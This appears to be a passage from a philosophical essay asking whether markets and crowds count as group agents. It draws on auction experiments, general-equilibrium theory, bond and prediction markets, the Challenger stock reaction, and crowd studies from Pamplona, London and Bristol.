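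Within that range, the auction's robustness comes from its rules. That alone doesn't show that no agent is responsible for it, because the sailing club also owes its robustness to a rule, majority voting. But the club's members vote on a decision and then carry it out, even if they voted against it, whereas bids in the auction lead to separate trades, and no trader has to do anything for the sake of the total.

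Traders have to honour bids they have come to regret, somewhat like the secretary who acquiesces, but each trader owes this to the other party to the trade. If efficiency dropped to 60 per cent, no trader would have failed to do her part, and none would have any reason to investigate. The company running the exchange might, and it could respond by collecting bids before matching them or by showing traders more market data, two of the changes that Sunder found can raise efficiency. That company may well be a group agent, in which case an efficient market is one of its goals.

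### What happens under a price cap

The idea that markets push back against price caps needs separate treatment, because it looks like situational robustness.

Some of the market's reaction to a price cap requires no purpose. In laboratory markets, a cap above the equilibrium price makes a difference, although standard theory says it shouldn't, because no one would have traded at such a high price anyway. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders reproduce many of these effects, though not all. Without a cap, a random seller whose cost is $50 asks for anything between $50 and $200, or $125 on average. A cap of $100 limits the seller to asks between $50 and $100, which lowers the average to $75. Prices may well change as a result, even though the seller is still choosing at random.

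A cap below the equilibrium price has larger effects. Suppose a bakery has 100 loaves a day, which would sell out at $4, and the city caps the price at $2. More than 100 people now want a loaf, so they come early and queue. If everybody's time is worth the same, the queue lengthens until each person spends $2 worth of time waiting, because more people would join if the wait were shorter. Each buyer again gives up $4 in total, half in money and half in time. Hayek made the general point in 1945, writing that when quoted prices are rigid, the same forces still work to a considerable extent through the other terms of the contract.

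But the queue has different effects from the higher price. The extra $2 used to go to the baker, who might have used it to bake more. Now 100 people lose time worth $200 in total, and nobody gains it. Where people's time differs in value, the bread also goes to different people, since someone with a free morning will outlast someone who would gladly have paid $4. When the robot changes its grip, the bottle still ends up standing, whereas the cap changes the result as well as people's behaviour. Each shopper still wants bread and the baker still wants money, but the market no longer produces the same outcome.

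The market's goal would be less informative if it were described more loosely, as rationing scarce goods in one way or another, because the market could never fail at it. If each buyer takes one loaf, 100 loaves can't go to more than 100 buyers, so any way of distributing them would meet the goal, even a lottery or a fight. The robot's goal was informative partly because the robot sometimes failed, knocking a cup to the floor.

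### One apple and one loaf

Getting goods to the people who value them most is a better candidate for the market's goal. This goal is clearly defined in laboratory markets, where values and costs are in dollars. Gjerstad and Shachat prove that such a market is equivalent to an economy in which each extra dollar adds the same amount to a trader's utility, however many she already has. So as long as everyone has enough to pay with, the total gain in dollars is an as-if objective, like the function that traffic minimises, and it doesn't depend on who starts out with the money.

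Outside the laboratory, what people will pay depends on what they own. The economist Takashi Negishi worked out in 1960 what happens to the as-if objective in that case. Under standard assumptions, he showed, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

given the goods available. Here uᵢ is the utility of person i. Her weight, αᵢ, is 1 divided by the amount that an extra unit of wealth would add to her utility in equilibrium. Because an extra dollar usually adds less for someone who already has many, rich people tend to have large weights.

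An economy with one apple and one loaf of bread shows the effect. Ann always spends 3/4 of her wealth on apples and the rest on bread, while Ben spends 1/4 of his on apples. Both goods can be cut into pieces. Ann starts with a share s of each good and Ben with the remainder. If the loaf costs 1 and the apple costs p, everything together is worth p + 1, and the amount the two of them spend on apples is

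¾s(p + 1) + ¼(1 − s)(p + 1).

The market clears when this equals p, the value of the one apple there is. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + 2s) / (3 − 2s).

| Ann's share of everything | Price of the apple in loaves | What Ann ends up with | What Ben ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3/7 | 1/4 of the apple, 1/28 of the loaf | 3/4 of the apple, 27/28 of the loaf |
| 50% | 1 | 3/4 of the apple, 1/4 of the loaf | 1/4 of the apple, 3/4 of the loaf |
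| 90% | 7/3 | 27/28 of the apple, 3/4 of the loaf | 1/28 of the apple, 1/4 of the loaf |

Fixed spending shares like these result from utility functions such as ¾ ln a + ¼ ln b for Ann, where a and b are her amounts of apple and bread. With these functions, and weights scaled to add up to 1, Ann's weight is s and Ben's is 1 − s. The market therefore maximises a sum in which their utilities count equally if she owns half of everything, and one in which her utility counts nine times as much as his if she owns 90 per cent.

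Both people's tastes and the total goods, one apple and one loaf, are the same in every row of the table. Only ownership differs, yet the quantity that the market maximises changes with it. By contrast, we would expect a robot that rights bottles in one person's kitchen to do the same in another's. All three market outcomes are Pareto efficient, so efficiency can't single out one as the market's aim and the others as failures.

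The idea that the market has a single, constant goal of serving people in proportion to their wealth fits Ann and Ben only because each owns the same fraction of both goods. If one person owns orchards and another owns wheat fields, nobody knows how wealthy either is until they know the prices, which the goal was supposed to predict. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we double all the numbers in Ann's utility function, her choices stay the same but her weight halves. So the weighted sum summarises an equilibrium that economists have already found by other means, and it isn't a reason to think that anything is aiming at it.

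The problem doesn't arise in some economies. If Ann and Ben both spent half their wealth on apples, the price of an apple would be 1 no matter who owned what. More generally, redistribution doesn't change total demand if every person, rich or poor, would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Real people don't, since poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on food.

### Almost any pattern of demand

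A market might still behave like a rational agent, even if that agent's tastes depended on who owned what. Macroeconomists often assume something like this when they model everyone in a country as one "representative agent" who earns the national income and decides how to spend it.

With ownership fixed, Ann and Ben do have such a representative. If each owns half, they jointly buy like a single shopper who spends half her budget on apples. If Ann owns 90 per cent, they buy like a shopper who spends 70 per cent on apples. Suppose an outside trader offers them both goods at a price of 1 each, and their joint wealth is 2. Together they will want 1 apple if each owns half, and 1.4 if Ann owns 90 per cent. A single shopper with settled tastes would buy the same basket both times, because the prices and the budget are the same.

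Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s how far this problem goes. Their theorem concerns excess demand, z(p), which lists for each good how much more of it people want at prices p than they own. Suppose everyone is rational in the usual sense, with consistent preferences that change smoothly, favour more over less and favour mixtures over extremes. Excess demand then has these properties:

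- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump.
- z(tp) = z(p) for any positive number t. If all prices double, people's possessions are worth twice as much too, and nobody buys anything different.
- p · z(p) = 0. The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, because everyone spends exactly what she has. Economists call this Walras's law.

Surprisingly, the converse also holds if we consider only prices above some minimum greater than zero. For any function with these three properties, there is an economy, with no more consumers than goods, in which every consumer is perfectly rational and total excess demand equals that function at those prices. Individual rationality therefore places almost no further restrictions on total excess demand. For example, a market of rational shoppers may pick basket A when B is available and later pick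 B when A is still available, which a single rational shopper wouldn't do.

A market can also have several equilibria. The same people with the same possessions could then settle at different sets of prices, which would generally come with different Negishi weights. Prices may also never settle. In 1960, Herbert Scarf described a small economy in which an imaginary auctioneer raises the price of any good in shortage and lowers the price of any good in surplus, yet prices circle the equilibrium forever.

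The theorem shows what is possible when the theorist can choose everyone's tastes and possessions freely. It doesn't show that actual markets behave wildly, and Smith's auctions didn't. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that observers who know individual incomes as well as prices can sometimes find that a market's behavior contradicts the theory, so individual rationality does have some observable effects on markets. But because of the theorem, we can't infer that a market resembles a rational individual just because its members are rational. Showing that a particular market resembles one requires evidence about that market.

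Alan Kirman used these results to criticise the representative agent in a 1992 article, *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* He argued that economists have no general justification for assuming that people who each maximise something will together act like one person who does. Even if a representative agent's choices match the group's now, it may respond differently from the group when conditions change. Ann and Ben illustrate this failure of situational robustness. An economist who fitted a representative shopper to them when their shares were equal would wrongly predict that taxing Ann and giving the money to Ben would leave their joint demand for apples unchanged.

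Kirman's most striking point is that a representative agent can reproduce everything a group buys and yet prefer one situation to another when every member of the group prefers the reverse. Economists have constructed examples of this. In such a case, someone who inferred the market's goal from its behaviour would attribute to it a goal that all its members oppose. Kirman was criticising a way of building economic models, not discussing group agency, but his argument weakens any attempt to establish a market's goals by showing that its purchases fit a utility function.

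### Orders without a scale of ends

In 1954 James Buchanan raised a more basic objection in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*. Three years earlier Kenneth Arrow had asked whether any procedure could combine individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society, and he had treated both voting and the market as such procedures. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking even with three voters and three options. If the voters rank the options as xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities of two to one prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

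Buchanan thought it was a mistake to call such a result irrational. He argued that only something with its own values can be rational or irrational, so the criticism assumes that society is a kind of organism that exists apart from its members. Individualists reject this assumption, so they have no reason to expect society's choices to form a consistent ranking. Buchanan added that in a market, society makes no choice at all. Each person chooses what to buy and sell, and these choices produce a distribution of goods that no one has ranked against the alternatives.

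Arrow later replied that collective consistency has a practical value, because without it the outcome can depend on the path taken to reach it. That is a good reason to want consistency from a voting procedure, but it doesn't show that the voters, or the traders, have a collective mind. The weakness of Buchanan's argument is that it would apply equally to the sailing club, which does need consistent decisions. If its members vote to sell the only boat and also vote to race it next month, the club can't carry out both decisions. A market doesn't have this problem, because no one has to act on its results as a whole. Buchanan's conclusion therefore seems safe for markets, even if it fails for clubs.

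Hayek drew a different line, between an economy and a market order. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he complained that the word "economy" is used for both. In the strict sense, an economy is a household, a farm or an enterprise, in which someone divides known means among competing ends according to a single scale of importance. A market order, which he called a "catallaxy", arises when many such economies adjust to one another, and it has no scale of ends that covers them all. This distinction separates firms from markets, though the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling likened the two to each other in the same year.

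The contrast was already implicit in Hayek's 1945 article, which describes the problem as one of using resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". When tin becomes scarce, a hospital supplier and a toy maker may both want the last tonne. If the toy maker pays more, it gets the tin without anyone comparing the importance of toys with that of medical equipment. A ministry that allocated tin would have to make that comparison, and could get it wrong. Patients may have good reason to complain about the market outcome, but they can't point to a priority that the market had and failed to follow.

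## Bond, share and prediction markets

A market with no stable goal might still have beliefs. Financial markets are likely candidates, because people trade in them on their opinions about the future. The price of a share depends on what traders expect the company to earn, and the price of a government's bonds depends partly on whether they expect it to repay. So journalists write that the markets have lost faith in a finance minister or doubt that a merger will go through.

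### The bond market's judgment

A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. Suppose a government has issued a bond that pays £4 a year forever and trades at £100, so a buyer earns 4 per cent. If investors begin to fear inflation or default, fewer of them want the bond at that price, and the price falls. At £80, the same £4 gives a new buyer 5 per cent, and the government will have to offer about that much on new borrowing. Commentators call this the bond market's judgment on the government.

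In *Social Objects* (1975), the British philosopher Anthony Quinton held that attributing a belief or a feeling to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to the members. On this summative view, the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions if all or most industrial workers are. Likewise, the bond market has lost confidence in a government when most of the people who trade its bonds have, and the market has no mind apart from theirs.

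A bond can fall in price without most traders holding the opinion that the fall seems to reflect. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and its long-term bonds fell steeply. Some investors sold because they distrusted the plan. But many pension funds had arrangements that obliged them to put up more cash as bond prices fell, and they raised it by selling bonds, which pushed prices down further. A fund manager who sold for this reason may well have thought the bonds were cheap. When the Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September, prices jumped, although the government's plan had not changed.

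In *Why are markets social groups?*, Balcerowski also starts from the way the financial press talks about markets, but he goes in the opposite direction from Quinton. He adapts Gilbert's account of groups and argues that people in a market share a readiness to trade with someone they have not yet picked. He also thinks a sale can count as a collective action, because buyer and seller share a standard for its success. That would make a market a group, as the village is, but the shared standard applies to each sale separately, so it doesn't give the market as a whole any beliefs.

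### Four contractors and one explosion

The best-known evidence for attributing knowledge to a market comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The four main contractors were Rockwell International, which built the shuttle and its main engines; Lockheed, which managed ground support; Martin Marietta, which made the external fuel tank; and Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets. The next day's *New York Times* reported that nobody had any idea of the cause. In June, a presidential commission blamed Thiokol's booster seals, which had lost their resilience in the cold.

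Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed the trading on the day of the crash. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. Five minutes later the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol because so many sell orders had come in. The other three shares kept trading, fell 5 to 9 per cent at their lowest, and then recovered much of the loss. Thiokol reopened about 6 per cent down and kept falling. Traders exchanged 1.74 million of its shares that day, compared with a daily average of about 100,000.

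| Company | Share of sales that went to NASA | Fall in share price on the day | Fall per percentage point of NASA sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | 18.23% | 11.86% | 0.65 |
| Rockwell International | 11.86% | 2.48% | 0.21 |
| Martin Marietta | 10.95% | 3.25% | 0.30 |
| Lockheed | 8.53% | 2.14% | 0.25 |

The last column helps to assess a suggestion by the blog Information Transfer Economics (2016) that Thiokol may have fallen furthest simply because it had the most NASA business to lose. Exposure did matter, because an earlier study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, found that any wider damage was limited to contractors that earned more than 5 per cent of their revenue from NASA. But Maloney and Mulherin calculate that exposure alone would have cost Thiokol about 4.5 per cent. Their calculation makes the rough assumption that a grounded shuttle costs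 each company in proportion to its NASA sales, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than two for exposure to explain the whole fall. Maloney and Mulherin add that the other companies relied more on government work in general (83 per cent of Lockheed's sales, against 40 per cent of Thiokol's), so blame would probably have hurt them more.

How the information reached the price is still unknown. Engineers at Thiokol knew about the seals and had recommended that morning that NASA postpone the launch. Maloney and Mulherin found no record of Thiokol insiders trading that day, although junior engineers would not have had to report a trade. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the crash and the halt avoided losses of only $113,575. Someone who knew that the other three companies were not at fault, and who kept buying their shares as they fell, would have gained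 0.53 per cent by the close, less than the Dow Jones index rose. Traders on the exchange floor may have worked out what had happened from the early sell orders, or telephoned people who understood rockets. In the following weeks, analysts at several brokerages thought the fall had been too large.

This ignorance matters for internal robustness, because the prices would look the same whether dozens of floor traders would each have come to suspect the boosters or one well-informed telephone call caused the fall. In the first case the fall would have happened whoever was at work that day, while in the second it depended on whoever made the call. The episode is also a single case, and people retell it because the price turned out to be right, though a random guess among four suspects would be right a quarter of the time. *Crowds and market caps* (Quiggin, 2005) quotes the version in James Surowiecki's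 popular book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which includes the verdict "the market was right".

Even if we grant that the market had a belief, it is hard to say what it believed. Thiokol lost about $200 million in value, and Maloney and Mulherin put the eventual cost of the blame at roughly the same amount: $7 million in settlements, $10 million forfeited to NASA, $40 million in profit forgone on repairs and $150 million on a contract for which the company stopped bidding. Suppose that $76 million of the fall reflected the expected delay to the shuttle programme, as the 4.5 per cent figure implies. The other $124 million could then reflect certainty about a penalty of $124 million, or a 60 per cent chance of one of $207 million. The share price is consistent with both opinions, whereas a person who held one of them could usually tell us which.

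### Prices that add up

Prediction markets remove this ambiguity by fixing the payout. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability. People trade these contracts on sites such as Polymarket and Manifold, on subjects from elections to the Oscars.

The prices are also fairly coherent, as we would expect of a rational believer. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and contracts that pay $1 if their candidate wins trade at $0.50, $0.30 and $0.30. A trader who sells one contract on each candidate collects $1.10, pays out $1 whoever wins, and keeps 10 cents. Her selling pushes the prices down, and others will copy her until the total is close to $1. If the prices had added up to $0.90, she would have bought one of each instead. This is called arbitrage, and she can do it without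 any opinion about the election.

Arbitrage has something in common with what List and Pettit call robust group rationality, the requirement that a group's procedure produce consistent and complete judgments whatever its members individually judge. Traders with conflicting opinions can still generate prices that add up to 1. But the market's judgments are incomplete, since a question has no price if nobody offers a contract on it. Traders also have reason to correct inconsistent prices only where the gain exceeds the trading fees. And coherent prices can be absurd, for example if a hopeless candidate stood at 0.98 and her two serious rivals at 0.01 each.

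A deeper difference between a person and a market is who loses money when the probabilities are incoherent. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used similar arithmetic in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that one person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone willing to buy all three contracts at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.30 will lose 10 cents whatever happens, and so has a reason to reconsider those beliefs. In a market, three strangers may have bought one contract each, and each of them may have been consistent. The arbitrageur's 10 cents comes from those three buyers, and there is no additional loser whose beliefs need correcting.

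### What a price of 0.70 means

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) showed that the price of a contract determines only a range within which the traders' average belief must lie. A price of 0.70 need not mean that traders on average think the event 70 per cent likely. Supporters of prediction markets had relied on Hayek's comparison of a market with a single, fully informed mind, but Manski found that argument too vague to establish what a price means.

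Manski assumes a very large number of traders with differing beliefs and fixed budgets. In his model, rich and poor traders hold the same mix of opinions, no trader is big enough to affect the price, and everyone maximises expected winnings. Each trader therefore bets her whole budget on "yes" if she thinks the event is more likely than the price implies, and on "no" otherwise.

At a price of 0.70, a dollar buys 1/0.70 "yes" contracts or 1/0.30 "no" contracts. There must be equally many of each, because every bet has two sides. So 70 per cent of the money has to be on "yes", and since budgets are unrelated to beliefs, 70 per cent of the traders must put the probability above 0.70. In general, the equilibrium price π satisfies

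π = P(q > π),

where q is a trader's own probability for the event and P(q > π) is the share of traders whose probability exceeds the price.

A market price of 0.70 is compatible with a wide range of average beliefs. If 70 per cent of the traders put the probability barely above 0.70 and the rest are sure the event won't happen, the average belief is about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so traders on average think the event is slightly more likely not to happen. If 70 per cent are certain it will happen and the rest are just below 0.70, the average is about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. The average can be anything between these limits, which for any price π are π² and 2π − π².

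Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that Manski had picked the most extreme case. Few people stake everything they have whenever a price differs slightly from their own estimate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, suppose instead that traders have logarithmic utility, so that each extra dollar matters less the more they already have. A trader with wealth y then buys

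x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means that she sells. Her demand is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price, so purchases and sales balance exactly when the price equals the average belief. With other common attitudes to risk and beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, they found that the price was typically within one point of the average.

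Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested the idea on the 2004 American presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and polls showed that 62 per cent of the public thought he was the more likely winner. Under every combination of assumptions they tried, the average belief that fitted both figures was close to 0.55. They concede that prices near 0.50 tend to be accurate anyway, so this was a fairly easy test.

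The reply makes Manski's widest gaps look unlikely in practice, but the price is still not a simple summary of opinion, because richer traders count for more. If two traders with logarithmic utility think an event 80 and 40 per cent likely, the price is 0.60 when they are equally rich and 0.70 when the more confident one has three times as much money as the other. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this weighting may improve forecasts, since people with a record of good judgment may grow richer. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) goes further and calls Manski's result a red herring, on the grounds that supporters claimed only that the price predicts well. That is a fair defence of prediction markets, but it abandons the summative reading, because a price can predict very well without matching what most traders, or even any of them, believe.

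### Pushing the price

Some traders want to move the price rather than profit from it. For example, a candidate's supporter may buy contracts to make the campaign look stronger. Adding such a trader tests the market's internal robustness, and the market passes if the other traders offset her effect on the price.

Laboratory markets sometimes stay accurate when some traders try to manipulate them. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders an incentive to distort the price. The other traders compensated by changing the prices they would accept, and the market stayed as accurate as before. But in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could ruin the accuracy of prices and mislead people who based forecasts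 on them.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest field experiment. For each of 817 Manifold markets, the researchers chose at random whether to buy enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, buy enough "no" shares to lower it by 5, or do nothing. Other traders pushed the prices part of the way back, quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, as were those on questions for which another forecasting site also gave a probability.

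These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and cheap to move. Manifold's users trade against an automatic market maker, a formula that raises the price of whatever people buy. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.55 costs about 106 units of the site's currency, worth roughly one dollar at the time, if the market starts with 1,000 shares of each kind in reserve. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than two dollars to move. Prices may correct faster when stakes are larger. When the economist Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks in the 1990s and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within 20 minutes.

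Rasooly and Rozzi also modelled why prices recover after manipulation and why the recovery stops. Someone who thinks an event 52 per cent likely will hold "yes" shares at a price of 0.50. If a manipulator raises the price to 0.55, that person switches to "no", which pushes the price back down. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, these reactions reversed only about 40 per cent of the manipulator's price change. When traders revised their beliefs all the way to the market price, the price did not recover at all. Recovery depends on traders being willing to disagree with the price, so those who treat it as the considered judgment of a wiser agent make it easier to manipulate.

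Moving a prominent market costs far more. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) examined 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*. They found 44,976 occasions on which one-sided trading accompanied a price move of at least five points. In the following days, news articles quoted the market's odds about 33 per cent more often than usual. Dividing the typical cost of such a move by the chance that the press would quote it gave $0.7 million to $1.0 million per quoted move. Ibrahim and Zaki don't claim that anyone manipulated these markets. Informed traders also buy heavily on one side, and a piece of news can both move the price and increase press coverage.

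*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market with very large traders, or "whales", and found that they could distort prices for a time. It recommends limits on order size, but Polymarket imposes no binding ones. A limit on how much one person may bet would help, and older prediction markets such as the Iowa Electronic Markets had one.

Other manipulators change the result rather than the odds. Polymarket offers contracts on whether the price of a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a few minutes, and it used to settle them on a single reading of that price. Traders could therefore win by nudging the price at the right moment. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the manipulators made $8.2 million in the rounds they interfered with and broke even in the others. In August 2026 Polymarket switched to an average of several readings, and the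 signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The company that ran the market, rather than the market itself, registered the failure and tried something else.

### Markets that climb

Describing a market as an agent can change what investors expect from it. In *Metaphors and the Market*, Morris, Sheldon, Ames and colleagues (2007) compared stock-market commentary that describes a price movement as a deliberate action, such as an index fighting its way higher, with commentary that describes it as the motion of an object, such as an index sliding or bouncing. Readers who saw action language were more inclined to expect the day's trend to continue than readers who saw object language or a plain description. Commentators also used action language more for rising prices than for falling ones.

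The effect makes sense, since someone fighting her way up a hill presumably wants to reach the top and will carry on tomorrow. But one day's change in a share index is a very poor guide to the next day's. An investor who expects the index to keep rising may therefore buy only because of the verb a commentator chose.

### Every sale has a buyer

Even if prices followed the evidence perfectly, no large trader could shift them, and they always added up, a market would still not have a purpose or act to achieve one, as the robot does. A contract's price may track a candidate's prospects as reliably as the robot tracks a bottle, but the robot uses what it registers to stand the bottle up, while the market doesn't use the price to achieve any goal of its own.

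People outside the market can supply a purpose. A company's board might decide to cancel a new product if the price of a contract on its success falls below 0.30. The price would then guide a decision, much as the robot's receptors guide its grip. But the purpose and the decision would belong to the company, which could just as well have consulted a panel of experts.

The market also doesn't act. On the day it is said to have dumped Morton Thiokol, investors sold 1.74 million of the company's shares, and other investors bought every one of them. An individual investor can get out of a share, but investors as a whole can only change the price at which they hold it. Nor does the bond market act when it is said to punish a government. Higher borrowing costs can force a change of policy, and in October 2022 the British government withdrew most of its tax cuts. A bank that had raised a customer's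 interest rate to force such a change would then have had to decide whether to lower it again. The bond traders had made no joint demand that they could drop, and each went on quoting whatever price suited her.

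## Crowds

A crowd looks much more like an agent than a bond market does, because its members are in one place and may move, shout or fight together, while bond traders seldom meet and need not want the same outcome. But the word "crowd" covers people packed too tightly to move freely, strangers caught in the same emergency, and people gathered for a cause. One event can fit all three descriptions, as when police trap a demonstration in a narrow street and people start to suffocate. The three still need separate treatment, because physical forces largely determine how a packed crowd moves, while what survivors and protesters do depends on what they think they have in common.

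### Circles in a packed square

The San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, opens at noon on 6 July in a square about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide, and more than 5,000 people squeeze in. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, filmed the crowd from balconies in four different years. They used software to measure the crowd's density by detecting heads, and its speed and direction by tracking how each patch of the image shifted between frames.

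The density rose steadily during the last hour, to an average of nearly six people per square metre and as many as nine in places. At first people moved little. About 30 minutes before noon, when the average reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together along roughly circular paths, taking about 18 seconds per circuit. Clockwise and anticlockwise circling were equally common. Such a group can weigh more than ten tonnes, enough to crush people against a wall.

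Like the jams on the ring road, the circling doesn't need anyone to start it. Gu and colleagues found no sound, sight or outside push that could have set the 18-second rhythm, which is much slower than steps or any other body movement. People at the entrances kept pressing in, but inside the dense crowd nobody seemed to be shoving on purpose, and people were trying to protect themselves.

The pattern easily survives a change of members, since it came back every year with a different crowd, in sun and in rain. Gu and colleagues also found it in videos of the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died in a crush. The people in Pamplona were waiting for a ceremony, whereas many of those in Duisburg were trying to get in or out, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on any one private aim.

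The circling looks less like the pursuit of a goal when conditions change. Once the festival has opened, a security team splits the crowd in two. The undivided crowd measured 23.1 metres across its narrower side, and the halves measured 10.0 and 9.1 metres. Both halves went on circling, but faster, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the width. By that rule, a circle that takes 18 seconds in the undivided crowd takes about 8 seconds in a crowd 10 metres wide. If the crowd had been aiming at an 18-second rhythm, we would expect it to act to keep that rhythm. The rule also doesn't show that the crowd aims to keep frequency times width constant, because a pendulum swings faster on a shorter string by an equally exact rule and has no aims.

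The theory that Gu and colleagues built to explain the circling doesn't mention aims. It treats the crowd as one body, where u is its displacement from its resting position, v is its velocity and p is the push that people's feet give it:

∂v/∂t = −γv + p − ku

∂p/∂t = −γₚp + γₚβv − α₂(p × v) × p

In the first equation, friction slows the crowd (−γv), the push drives it (p), and the surrounding bodies and walls press it back (−ku). In the second, the push fades on its own, grows in the direction the crowd is already moving, and, because of the last term, turns away from that direction. β sets how strongly movement feeds the push. When β is low, the crowd stays at rest. Above a critical value, the velocity keeps following the push while the push keeps turning away from it, so both rotate continuously. No term in either equation represents a place that anyone wants to reach.

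A few seconds before noon, the same crowd also stops moving and everyone holds up a red handkerchief, a custom that people have to learn. Most of them are locals who know it. If 5,000 strangers who had never heard of the festival took their places, they would presumably start circling too, but they wouldn't hold up handkerchiefs.

### Survivors of the London bombings

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Three attacked Underground trains and one attacked a bus. Survivors on the trains waited more than 15 minutes for professional rescuers.

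One old theory predicts that people in this position will panic. According to *Everyone for themselves*, a 2009 comparative study of emergency survivors by Drury, Cocking and Reicher, the theory of "mass panic" holds that a crowd is less intelligent and more emotional than a person alone, so it overreacts to danger. On this account, fear then spreads from one person to the next, the bonds between people dissolve, and everyone tries to save themselves.

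The same researchers, Drury, Cocking and Reicher, looked for such behaviour in London. *The Nature of Collective Resilience* analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. It found that selfish behaviour was rare and mutual help more common. People shared water, tied tourniquets and lifted the injured. Some worked together to remove train doors, and passengers filed out in an orderly way.

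At least some survivors also described a sense of unity with the strangers around them. Drury and colleagues trace this unity to the shared danger, since survivors believed they might still die after the explosions. They also found a link between feeling united and helping.

These accounts are memories, and may be incomplete or distorted. Someone who pushed past an injured passenger has a good reason not to mention it, although witnesses are a partial check because they had less reason to protect that person's reputation. The dead can't describe how others treated them, and newspapers' praise for Londoners' solidarity in the following days may have influenced what people remembered. The link between unity and helping is also hard to interpret, because a person who helped a stranger may feel close to that stranger afterwards. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that people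 normally panic, but only moderately in favour of the claim that shared identity caused the help.

Removing a train door together is a joint action, much like a rescue on a beach, but it doesn't make all the survivors a group agent. People in one carriage couldn't decide anything for people in the next, and how each survivor saw the others explains the pattern of helping.

### The crowd mind and its critics

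The idea of mass panic goes back to the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued in *The Crowd* (1895) that people in a crowd acquire a collective mind. In his view, anonymity makes them feel invincible, emotions spread among them like an infection, and they follow suggestions almost as if hypnotized. Le Bon's crowd mind would be a poor candidate for a group agent in Pettit's sense, because he thought crowds could neither reason nor want anything for long.

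The American psychologist Floyd Allport denied in 1924 that a crowd has a mind of its own. He argued that only individuals have nervous systems, so only they think and feel. In his view, a crowd attracts people who already have similar impulses, and seeing others act on those impulses strengthens each person's own. He held that the individual in a crowd behaves as he would alone, "only more so".

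Neither theory explains restraint very well. If Le Bon were right, an angry crowd would attack whatever is nearest. Allport can explain why people who hate the police attack them, but a crowd usually also contains people who would like free goods or who enjoy breaking things. If being in a large group makes all of them bolder, the violence should spread to many other targets.

### What the crowd in St Pauls left alone

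The best-known evidence of restraint comes from St Pauls, a poor district of Bristol, England, with a large Black population. On 2 April 1980, police raided a café there, and a crowd attacked them. By evening the police had withdrawn from the district, and they stayed away for several hours. The social psychologist Stephen Reicher interviewed participants, compared their accounts with other records, and published his study in 1984.

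The crowd threw stones at police and their cars. Later, people burned a bank and looted shops, mainly those owned by outsiders. They left homes and most locally owned shops alone. When somebody broke the window of a passing bus, others in the crowd called it stupid and nobody did the same. Participants chased the police to the edge of St Pauls and stopped there, although nothing prevented them from going further.

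Participants described themselves to Reicher as members of the St Pauls community. The Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds* explains that, for some of them, this meant being oppressed by the police, exploited by financial institutions and poor in a rich society. These grievances match their targets, which were the police, financial institutions and symbols of luxury. They also help explain why the crowd stayed within St Pauls, since a crowd that wants the police out of its district has no reason to follow them into the next one.

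Reicher's explanation doesn't require a leader. In a confused situation, someone who thinks of herself as a person from St Pauls will look to the others to work out what people from St Pauls ought to do. If she sees a stone hit a police car, the attack fits what she already thinks the community stands for, so she may throw one too. If the stone hits a bus instead, the attack doesn't fit, and she ignores it or objects. Anyone can suggest a target by attacking it, but the attack spreads only if enough people recognise it as something "we" would do.

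Reicher and others later developed this into a general model of crowd behaviour. According to *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"*, which draws on that model, people use their shared view of who they are to judge what conduct is proper and possible. This shared view therefore enables them to act together and limits what they do.

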